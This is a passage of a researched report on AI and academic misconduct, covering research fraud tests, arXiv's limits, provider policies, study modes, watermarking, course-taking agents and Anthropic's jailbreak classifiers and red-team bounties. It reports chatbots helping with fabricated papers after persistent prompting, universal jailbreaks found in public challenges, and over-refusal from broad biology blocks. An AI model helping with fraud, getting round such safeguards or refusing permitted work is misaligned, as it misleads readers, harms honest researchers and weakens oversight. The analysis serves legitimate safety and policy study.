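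Such papers are easy to produce in bulk because a researcher can change the factor or the condition and run the same program again. Suppose a researcher tests 700 survey answers for a link to depression, and none of them has one. By the usual standard, chance alone produces a "significant" result 5% of the time, so about 35 of the answers will appear to be linked to depression, and each could become a paper.

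Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when researchers run many tests. Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 papers on depression, counting each as one test, and only 13 of the results remained significant. The other 15 links may still be real. But the correction covered only tests that led to a paper in the collection. If the papers' authors had run many more and discarded the failures, a fair correction would be stricter.

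Many papers also used only some of the available data without explaining why. Two studied the same link between diabetes and a measure of inflammation, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. Authors who can choose which years to include can try different ranges until a link appears.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that some of the papers came from paper mills, secretive businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to researchers who need publications. They suggest that AI helps the mills with both analysis and writing. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of publication. Chatbots can't have started the rise, because the number of papers had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Ready-made programs for downloading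 and analysing the survey data better explain how the rise began, though chatbots may have helped to sustain it.

The formulaic papers are not strictly fabricated, since the survey took place and the authors presumably ran their analyses. Choosing data to get a result can be misconduct, but a reader can't tell from the paper whether the author did so deliberately. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), published alongside the study, notes that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals and describes ways for editors and reviewers to recognise them.

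### Studies that nobody carried out

Wholly invented studies are the most serious of the four kinds and the hardest to count. One clue is the authors' names, because language models tend to reuse the same names for experts, often Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw that traced such names through hundreds of AI-generated papers, articles and books. The pair appear as volcano experts, astronauts and podcast hosts as well as academic co-authors.

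A repeated name is only a clue, because some real people are called Marcus Chen. It also exposes only fakes with invented authors, which are fairly unusual because most people who fabricate research want the credit and put their own names on the paper.

Someone who does that, checks the references and deletes the stock phrases leaves little for these methods to find. The data may not expose the fraud either. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers used ChatGPT to produce a convincing fake medical article and a fake medical dataset. An editor may need the original records to expose a competent fake, or another team may have to repeat the study. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such papers exist.

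### Will chatbots help to fabricate a paper?

Researchers can test how readily chatbots would help with research fraud. In the best-known test, Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, gave 13 models requests that ranged from innocent to malicious. Alemi works at Anthropic but ran the project in his own time. One request came from an amateur asking where to post ideas about gravity, and another from a user who wanted to submit worthless papers under a competitor's name. Another language model rated how much each reply helped. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a March 2026 *Nature* report reprinted in Scientific American, describes the results.

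The results depended heavily on whether the user stopped after one message. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. When the user followed up with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests. Claude models resisted most, while Grok models and early versions of GPT resisted least. Grok-4 resisted some requests at first, but in one case it wrote a machine-learning paper with made-up results and told the user that the paper was fictional.

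The figures for "help" include replies that only gave information a fraudster could use, which is much less serious than writing a fake paper. Anthropic used a stricter test for its own model, counting only content that somebody could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30%.

Claude won a test designed by an Anthropic employee and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an independent comparison is useful. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, provides one. It has 270 research scenarios, each in five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, with varying degrees of openness, and the fifth is a legitimate request. On average, 16 models refused 79% of the most open requests for misconduct and 28% of the least open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again did relatively well. Newer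 models usually refused more often than older ones from the same company, so models released since the test may do better.

Models often help with research misconduct even when they can recognise it. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models whether fulfilling each request would be misconduct. The models said yes for 91% of the least open requests, but refused only 33% of those requests when asked to do the work. They also said yes for about a quarter of the legitimate requests, so some of the 91% may reflect a tendency to say yes to any such question.

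Reminding the models of the principles of responsible research raised refusals of misconduct from 58% to 86%. It also raised wrongful refusals of legitimate requests from 2% to 4%. Because most researchers are honest, even that small increase could block more legitimate requests than misconduct. If 100 of 10,000 requests involve misconduct, the reminder would stop 28 more of them and wrongly refuse 198 more of the other 9,900. The actual number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, because the study made its legitimate requests deliberately ambiguous and most everyday requests are not.

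These tests measure what models will do for a determined user, not how many users make such requests. Refusals also don't prevent invented references, which usually come from ordinary requests for sources.

### arXiv's new limits

Preprint sites face the most immediate pressure because they publish papers without full peer review. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of its policies. That was twice as many as two years earlier. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's moderators were struggling to keep up. Submissions to its artificial-intelligence category had grown more than sixfold.

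arXiv's first major restriction, in the autumn of 2025, applied to computer science. It stopped accepting review articles, which summarise other people's research, unless they had already passed peer review, and gave the large amount of AI-generated material as a reason. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning with two detection methods. AI-generated text was indeed more common in review papers than in others. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that they accounted for almost six times as many AI-generated papers. The rule therefore reaches only about one in seven of the papers it was meant to address, and it also excludes reviews that people wrote themselves. In the category on computers and society, it could remove half of all papers.

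At the beginning of October 2026, arXiv went further and limited everyone in every field to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the limit. According to Avasthi, arXiv reasons that the time needed to write a paper used to keep submissions at a level volunteers could handle, and that AI has removed that restraint. She objects that the pace of science now depends on how many papers the moderators have time to read. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the cap has sharpened the debate about how to protect the quality of the literature.

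The cap should reduce the moderators' workload, and it will hinder anyone who produces papers in bulk under one name. It does much less about invented references, which typically appear in otherwise ordinary papers by people who may submit only once or twice a year. Automatic reference checks would address that problem more directly, but moderators would have to look up the flagged references by hand, and at the three language-technology conferences nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms.

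## How providers respond to academic misuse

Chatbot companies could step in while a student is using the chatbot, whereas universities and journals mostly deal with finished work. Some of the companies' rules already give them grounds to do so. In practice, they have mostly built study modes that make the chatbot teach instead of giving answers, and students can usually switch these off.

### What the rules prohibit

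OpenAI's policy bans "academic dishonesty" in a section on deception and interference with people's education. The changelog for the version in force since November 20, 2026 mentions changes on model training, teenagers and high-stakes uses, but none on schoolwork.

In an older policy, Anthropic told users not to "plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty". Its current rule prohibits submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", and Anthropic lists it under fraud, alongside phishing and fake IDs. The new wording also covers people outside education, such as a freelance writer whose client has banned AI. But the rule is unclear when a student declares her use of Claude in a course that forbids it. She has given attribution but has no permission, and the "or" could mean that she needs both or that either is enough.

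Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, doesn't mention academic dishonesty. Its closest rule forbids claiming that generated content "was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". The table shows how the three companies' rules seem to apply to some common cases.

| What the student does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a chatbot's essay as her own where AI is banned | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if she claims to have written it alone |
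| Submits the essay with a declaration where AI is banned | Probably prohibited | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Looks up a fact in a closed-book exam | Prohibited | Unclear | Prohibited only if it counts as a "deceptive action" |
| Submits the essay with a declaration where AI is allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. But none of the three rules is easy to enforce against a student, because the violation usually happens when the student submits the work, on a website the company can't see.

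OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* tells teachers that undisclosed AI work may be against the company's terms of use, on the grounds that users must be at least 13 and need a parent's permission until they are 18. That reason does not apply when a lecturer's students are all adults.

Anthropic restricts how universities use Claude to judge misconduct. If a university relies on Claude's recommendation to find a student guilty, a qualified person must review the recommendation first, and the university must tell the student that it used AI.

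### Why chatbots seldom refuse homework

A chatbot that receives a homework request usually has no information about what the course allows. California State University San Marcos warns students in *Academic Integrity and AI* that even brainstorming with AI can be a violation if they don't have permission.

Even if OpenAI knows that a user is a university student, it may not know whether she is allowed to use ChatGPT for a particular assignment. The University of Southern California gives students access to ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, but in *Generative AI and ChatGPT Edu* it asks instructors to make clear that this access does not change what their courses allow.

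Refusing every request that looks like homework would block many honest students. It would do little to stop dishonest ones, who could ask for a "sample essay" or say they were teachers. Companies also have a commercial reason to be lenient, since schoolwork accounts for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT messages a week and a student who gets a refusal can switch to a rival chatbot.

OpenAI's broader guidance for its models, the Model Spec, also discourages them from overruling users. The company revised it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

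These two values can conflict when a student asks for a finished essay. Writing it follows her instructions but may leave her less able to write the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage suggesting that in such conflicts the model may help a user see that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments", but shouldn't act as though she had already made that choice. This would let ChatGPT suggest that the student try a first draft herself, then write the essay for her if she still wanted it.

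The new Spec also tells models to follow relevant social and professional norms, which could include a school's honour code. That might justify a refusal if the student mentions that her teacher has banned AI. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Homework without a stated rule about AI is one such case.

### How study modes work

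Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all users that August. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, and Google added guided learning to Gemini about a week later. All three work similarly. When a student asks for the solution to an equation, the chatbot asks what she has tried, gives a hint, waits for her answer and checks whether she understands before moving on.

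At its launch, ChatGPT's study mode was an ordinary model with an extra set of written instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal. Under these instructions, the model was not to do students' homework for them. It was also not to solve a maths problem in its first reply, but to work through it with the student, asking one question at a time. OpenAI said this approach let it make changes quickly but led to some inconsistent behaviour, and that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

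In all three products, students chose whether to use the mode and could leave it at any time. OpenAI initially gave parents and schools no way to lock the mode on, but said it might consider such controls later.

A company that builds its own tutoring app on OpenAI's models can be stricter, because developers' instructions take priority over users'. In an example from the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, a developer has told the model to give hints instead of answers, and a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model is supposed to keep giving hints. A school can therefore use a tutor whose restrictions pupils can't simply turn off, though pupils can still open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab.

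### A stricter default for teenagers

OpenAI went further on August 18, 2026, when it introduced a separate version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves people into this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Unlike with the original study mode, teenagers therefore don't have to choose the learning features.

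ChatGPT for Teens includes study mode, quizzes and "Study Hours", and parents can manage the settings (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens With Stronger AI Safeguards*, 2026). Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes "Study Mode on a timer", so Study Hours apparently lets a family turn the mode on at set times.

Another feature, the Responsible Homework Reminder, is meant to detect attempts to avoid doing an assignment. *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT for Teens refuses to do kids' homework* (Keverenge, 2026) presents this as a refusal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* describes it more mildly, with the chatbot steering students towards working out the answer instead of writing an essay they can paste in. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) similarly describes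 study support "designed to help students learn".

The difference matters because a student can ignore a reminder. A good test would be to use teenagers' accounts to submit real assignments, keep asking for the answer after each reminder, and count how often the chatbot eventually writes something a student could hand in. Models that at first refuse to help with research fraud often comply when the user persists, and the same may be true of homework.

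The teenage version also does not cover most university students, because they are adults. Younger students can try to pass as adults or use another company's chatbot.

### Do students learn more?

The case for study modes rests partly on evidence that ordinary chatbots can harm learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI assistance, but when they lost it after about ten minutes, they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

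Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get quick answers come to expect them, so they lose practice at working through difficulties. If this is right, a tutor that withholds the answer should do less harm. But the trials tested people immediately after ten minutes of help, which is weak evidence of the effects over a whole school year. The trials also did not include the companies' study modes.

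An earlier experiment comes closer to testing one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutor version that gave hints, and the rest had only their books and notes. All then took an exam without AI.

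| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor version avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores, even though it greatly improved practice scores. A student or parent who judged the tutor by the practice scores would greatly overestimate how much students had learned from it.

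The results may also overstate how well the companies' study modes work. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes, whereas a general study mode has to work these out by itself. More importantly, students assigned to the tutor could not switch to the ordinary version. When a study mode is optional, the students who would copy the answers are the most likely to leave it off.

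### The objection to optional modes

An optional study mode does not stop a student who only wants the answer, because the student can easily switch back to the regular chatbot. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, objects more broadly that companies have designed chatbots to be agreeable and fast, while parents and teachers have long insisted on the harder path because that is where children learn.

When OpenAI launched study mode, it essentially replied that the mode is for students who want to learn. This is a reasonable but limited answer. Many students open a chatbot because they are stuck, and some of them would rather have a hint than a solution. The mode could keep some students from drifting into copying, even if it doesn't deter those who intended to copy from the start.

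Whether study mode does so depends on how students use it. Companies could use their own records to measure how often students leave the mode in the middle of an assignment and then ask for the answer. They wouldn't need to know any course's rules. This would be more informative than counting everyone who has ever tried the mode, because a student can revise with it one day and switch it off to write an essay the next.

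By making its teenage version automatic, OpenAI partly concedes the objection that the students the mode is meant for won't always choose it themselves. The company seems to think adults should decide for themselves.

### Blocking answers during an exam

Chinese companies have switched off a chatbot feature for a few days at a time. More than 13 million students registered for China's national university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, in June 2025. During exam hours, several popular chatbots, including Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi, stopped answering questions about photographs, Bloomberg News reported. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao also refused to answer photographed exam questions. Users who asked why were told that the restriction was there to keep the exam fair.

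The block suits this exam unusually well because candidates across the country sit it on the same few days and none may use a chatbot. The companies therefore don't need to know each course's rules. A photograph is also the quickest way to copy a printed question full of formulas or diagrams.

The block was a backup, because candidates already couldn't take phones into the exam hall. Anyone who smuggled one in could still type out a question or use a foreign chatbot. So the absence of a scandal would not show that the block had worked.

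The block also inconvenienced everyone else who wanted help with a photograph, including university students with their own work. A few days of this may be acceptable for an exam that matters so much to a candidate's future. Extending the block to ordinary coursework would be much harder, because some students have an essay due on any given day of the year.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI gave university students in the United States and Canada free access to its paid ChatGPT plan until the end of May, a period that included many final exams.

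### How text watermarking works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that would let a company recognise its own chatbot's writing later. A chatbot writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and there are usually several reasonable choices for the next one. In a simple kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step, and the chatbot slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

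In text written without the watermark, about half the tokens will be green by chance. The number of standard deviations above this level is

z = (green tokens − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose the chatbot chooses green 70% of the time. The table shows what happens when a student submits its text unchanged, and when she rewrites it so that only half the tokens still carry the pattern.

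| Length in tokens | Unchanged text | Half rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | z = 2 | z = 1 |
| 100 | z = 4 | z = 2 |
| 400 | z = 8 | z = 4 |

A score of 2 or more occurs by chance in about one human text in 40, which is far too often to justify an accusation of cheating. A score of 4 or more occurs in about one in 30,000. The method therefore works well for long essays, even after moderate editing, but poorly for short answers.

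Unlike the detectors universities use, a watermark shouldn't make false accusations more likely for people writing in a second language, because its secret key is unrelated to how anyone naturally writes.

### Why watermarks have not settled the matter

OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to release it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

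OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the watermark resisted light paraphrasing, but that a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It was also worried about stigmatising non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. The watermark would correctly show that they had used ChatGPT, but a teacher might wrongly treat that as cheating.

Google released a watermark called SynthID. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a version for text that chooses among possible words through a series of small random contests. Google tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, and users rated watermarked and ordinary replies about equally. It also published the code so that other developers could use it. The experiment shows that a watermark need not spoil the writing, but it doesn't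 show whether students would switch to a chatbot without one.

A watermark can identify only the output of models that use it. A student who wants to avoid Gemini's watermark can use a chatbot without one, or run an openly available model on her own computer with the watermark turned off. If only one company marked its text, the watermark would mostly identify students who didn't know about it or had nothing to hide.

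Some schoolwork also can't be watermarked, because a watermark is a pattern in a chatbot's choice of words and some answers allow no choice. A chatbot can begin an essay on the French Revolution in many ways, but it can give only one correct answer to 17 × 23. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a chatbot wrote the text, and the teacher needs to know whether the course allowed it.

### Agents that take the course

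An agent is an AI program that can carry out a task by itself, for example by operating a web browser. A student using an ordinary chatbot still has to copy each quiz question and enter the answer. An agent can open the course website from the student's account, read the material, answer the quizzes and post in the class discussion while she does something else. Watermarks don't help against most of this, because ticking a quiz answer produces no text to watermark.

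Anthropic makes users responsible for anything their agents do through browsers and connected systems. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* confirms that the company's ordinary rules still apply, so a student who has Claude submit a quiz is responsible for the submission. Like the rule on essays, this assigns blame but does little to prevent cheating.

Other companies have given mixed signals. In October 2025 a user posted a video of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, completing an online course on Coursera. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this," though his company was promoting Comet to students at the time. A month earlier, Google had tested a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser that appeared on course websites and offered AI answers about what was on the screen. Google paused the test after teachers objected.

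Course platforms have limited means of keeping AI agents out. Some agents run on the provider's computers, and in 2025 OpenAI began adding a digital signature to its agent's web requests, which lets websites recognise and block them. But an agent in a student's browser uses her computer and login, so its clicks look much like hers. Instructure, which makes the widely used platform Canvas, acknowledged in 2025 that it couldn't completely block such tools.

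Instructure has also worked with OpenAI on assignments in which students talk to a chatbot that their teacher has set up, and the teacher can see the conversation. This gives teachers evidence of how a student worked, which a finished essay often doesn't show. But an AI agent could in principle hold the conversation for the student, unless the student is supervised.

Providers' best reason for not refusing schoolwork is that a chatbot usually can't tell whether a pasted question comes from a graded quiz. This reason is weaker for agents, because an agent working through a course website can often see the course name, the time limit and any notice that forbids AI. If the site asks the student to confirm that the work is her own, the agent may have to tick the box for her. A provider could train its agent to stop at that point and hand control back to the student, without restricting anyone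 who only wants an explanation.

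## How providers respond to jailbreak attempts

Providers enforce their rules on dangerous content much more strictly than their rules on schoolwork, because dangerous requests are easier to judge. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a student is allowed to use it for an essay, but it doesn't need that kind of information to refuse instructions for a chemical weapon. OpenAI's model updates in 2023 reduced toxic replies and made many shared jailbreak prompts less effective. OpenAI and Anthropic now also run filters for the most dangerous subjects, which can stop a reply even when a jailbreak prompt gets past the model's training.

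### One forbidden request

Suppose a user asks Claude how to purify a restricted chemical for a weapon. Claude will normally refuse because of its training. The user then asks again with a jailbreak prompt copied from a forum. A classifier checks the new prompt, and if Claude begins to answer, a classifier also checks the reply as Claude writes it. If the reply turns harmful partway through, the system cuts it off.

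When Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model open to everyone, blocks a request on certain subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these subjects as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Someone with an innocent question about a virus can still get an answer, but a malicious user doesn't get the strongest model's help.

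Anthropic can also act against the account, using automated systems and human reviewers. It warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and it may ban them for repeated violations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, it generally doesn't ban anyone for a single request for sexually explicit content. For businesses that build on Claude, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so violations by a few customers could presumably lead to a warning for the company. Banned users can still log in to file an appeal.

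### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic trains using a written list of rules called a constitution. The constitution lists permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes both harmful and harmless requests and replies. The developers then translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques for variety. One classifier learns from the examples to recognise harmful prompts. The other learns to estimate, after each token of a reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. When a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the list and generate new examples.

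Anthropic's researchers first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part, according to the company's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any question in a field. This is the most dangerous kind, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need help with most of them. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. After two months and more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a method that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

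But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use. The researchers tested an improved version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The improved version used 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, which could be due to chance.

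The good results therefore come from two versions. People failed to break a version that was too strict to use, while the practical one was tested only against machine-written attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. It held for five days before four entrants got all eight forbidden questions answered, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

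### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's classifiers, which checks each reply together with the prompt because a sentence that is harmless in one conversation can be dangerous in another.

To save money, a very cheap check comes first. Claude's neural network produces long lists of numbers for every token it processes. The cheap check, called a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This costs almost nothing because the network has already calculated the numbers. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

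final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all requests, or less than 1% of what the probe sent on. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first only checks whether the conversation is about a risky topic, such as biology.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs for guarding a model. They counted a serious weakness when a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

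| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final design costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table's figures, the fall is only about a third, because the first-generation design flagged 0.073% of real traffic in the newer study.

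The gain in security is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final design were no stronger than the first, testers would find three or four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

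A successful jailbreak can still make a model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of very hard science questions right, but only 32% with one jailbreak method and 49% with another.

These classifiers only block help with weapons. The most common jailbreak prompts in WildChat were mostly for erotica, so Anthropic's best-tested defence does little to block what most users of those prompts seemed to want.

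### Abuse that shows only across accounts

A filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss abuse in which every conversation looks innocent. In late September 2024, Anthropic found such a case with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which had grouped together a large number of conversations, from many accounts, asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated, found a network of automated accounts producing spam meant to rank highly in search results, and removed it.

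Tamkin and colleagues describe another network that used one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic banned those accounts for acting together rather than for the content. In a third case, the tool led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude.

The safety version of the tool, unlike the research version, can link its results to individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff may use it. They read flagged conversations before acting, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of how the tool grouped their conversations. This protects innocent users whose conversations resemble a spammer's.

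Anthropic also used the tool to look for its filters' mistakes. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The two were fairly well correlated (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The disagreements were more useful because they exposed the filters' errors. The filters wrongly flagged requests for résumé help, probably because résumés contain so much personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

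A missed conversation isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, since Claude may have refused the request. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the filters share.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to the July update of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table compares this with earlier figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

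| Period | Banned accounts | Rules named as grounds for action |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The longer list of rules may explain some of the rise in late 2025, but not the nearly eightfold rise that followed, because the list was the same in both periods. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detection or removed more people in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. A few large networks could also account for much of the total, because a spammer can open 100,000 accounts automatically and each banned account is counted separately. Someone who spends months jailbreaking Claude from one account adds at most one ban.

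The total number of bans also depends on how much of the abuse a company catches, as with universities' misconduct records, so bans can rise while misuse falls. For example, if a company catches 10% of 100,000 abusive accounts and later catches 50% of 40,000, its bans double from 10,000 to 20,000.

Anthropic's page doesn't break down the bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many involved jailbreak attempts. The only flagged content it includes figures for is child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads to known images.

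Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those appealed, up from 4.2% in late 2024. If 10.6% of all the bans in 2026 were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

### Paying people to attack the model

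Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses in its guardrails. It runs these programmes through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws. Participants have permission to do things that would otherwise break Anthropic's rules.

The public challenge of February 2025 was open to almost anyone. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000. Many people who write jailbreak prompts say they do it for fun, and a contest lets them do so legitimately.

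Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate accounts that kept setting them off. But someone who planned to use or sell a jailbreak would have had a reason not to enter.

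Governments also test models before release. Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

### One model, two versions

Some professionals need answers that filters block. A security engineer may have to write an attack to check that her company's defences work, and her prompt can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic addresses this by checking in advance who the customer is.

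Anthropic released one model in two versions on November 9, 2026, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

The safeguards make little difference to many other tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards would affect a virologist much more than this gap suggests, because Fable passes most biology research requests to a weaker model.

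Vetted access works less well for people without an employer to vouch for them. A student learning about computer security or an independent researcher may have a good reason to ask but no organisation to apply through. Approval covers a whole organisation, so Anthropic also has to trust that organisation to control what its staff do.

### The cost to innocent users

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every biology question. A user who asked what her blood test meant could get an answer from a weaker model instead. This was deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before.

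Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to block nearly all biology requests. The company feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and training a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let everyone else use the model in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, especially since most blocked users still got an answer from a weaker but still capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there.

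Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further, by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1 in early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects made up all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were about cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%), so programmers probably ran into the safeguards more often than people with medical questions.

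Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones. If so, most of the requests they no longer block were harmless. But these percentages give only the change. People outside the company can't tell how common over-refusal is now without knowing how many requests Fable still blocks and what share of those are harmless.

### The cost to privacy

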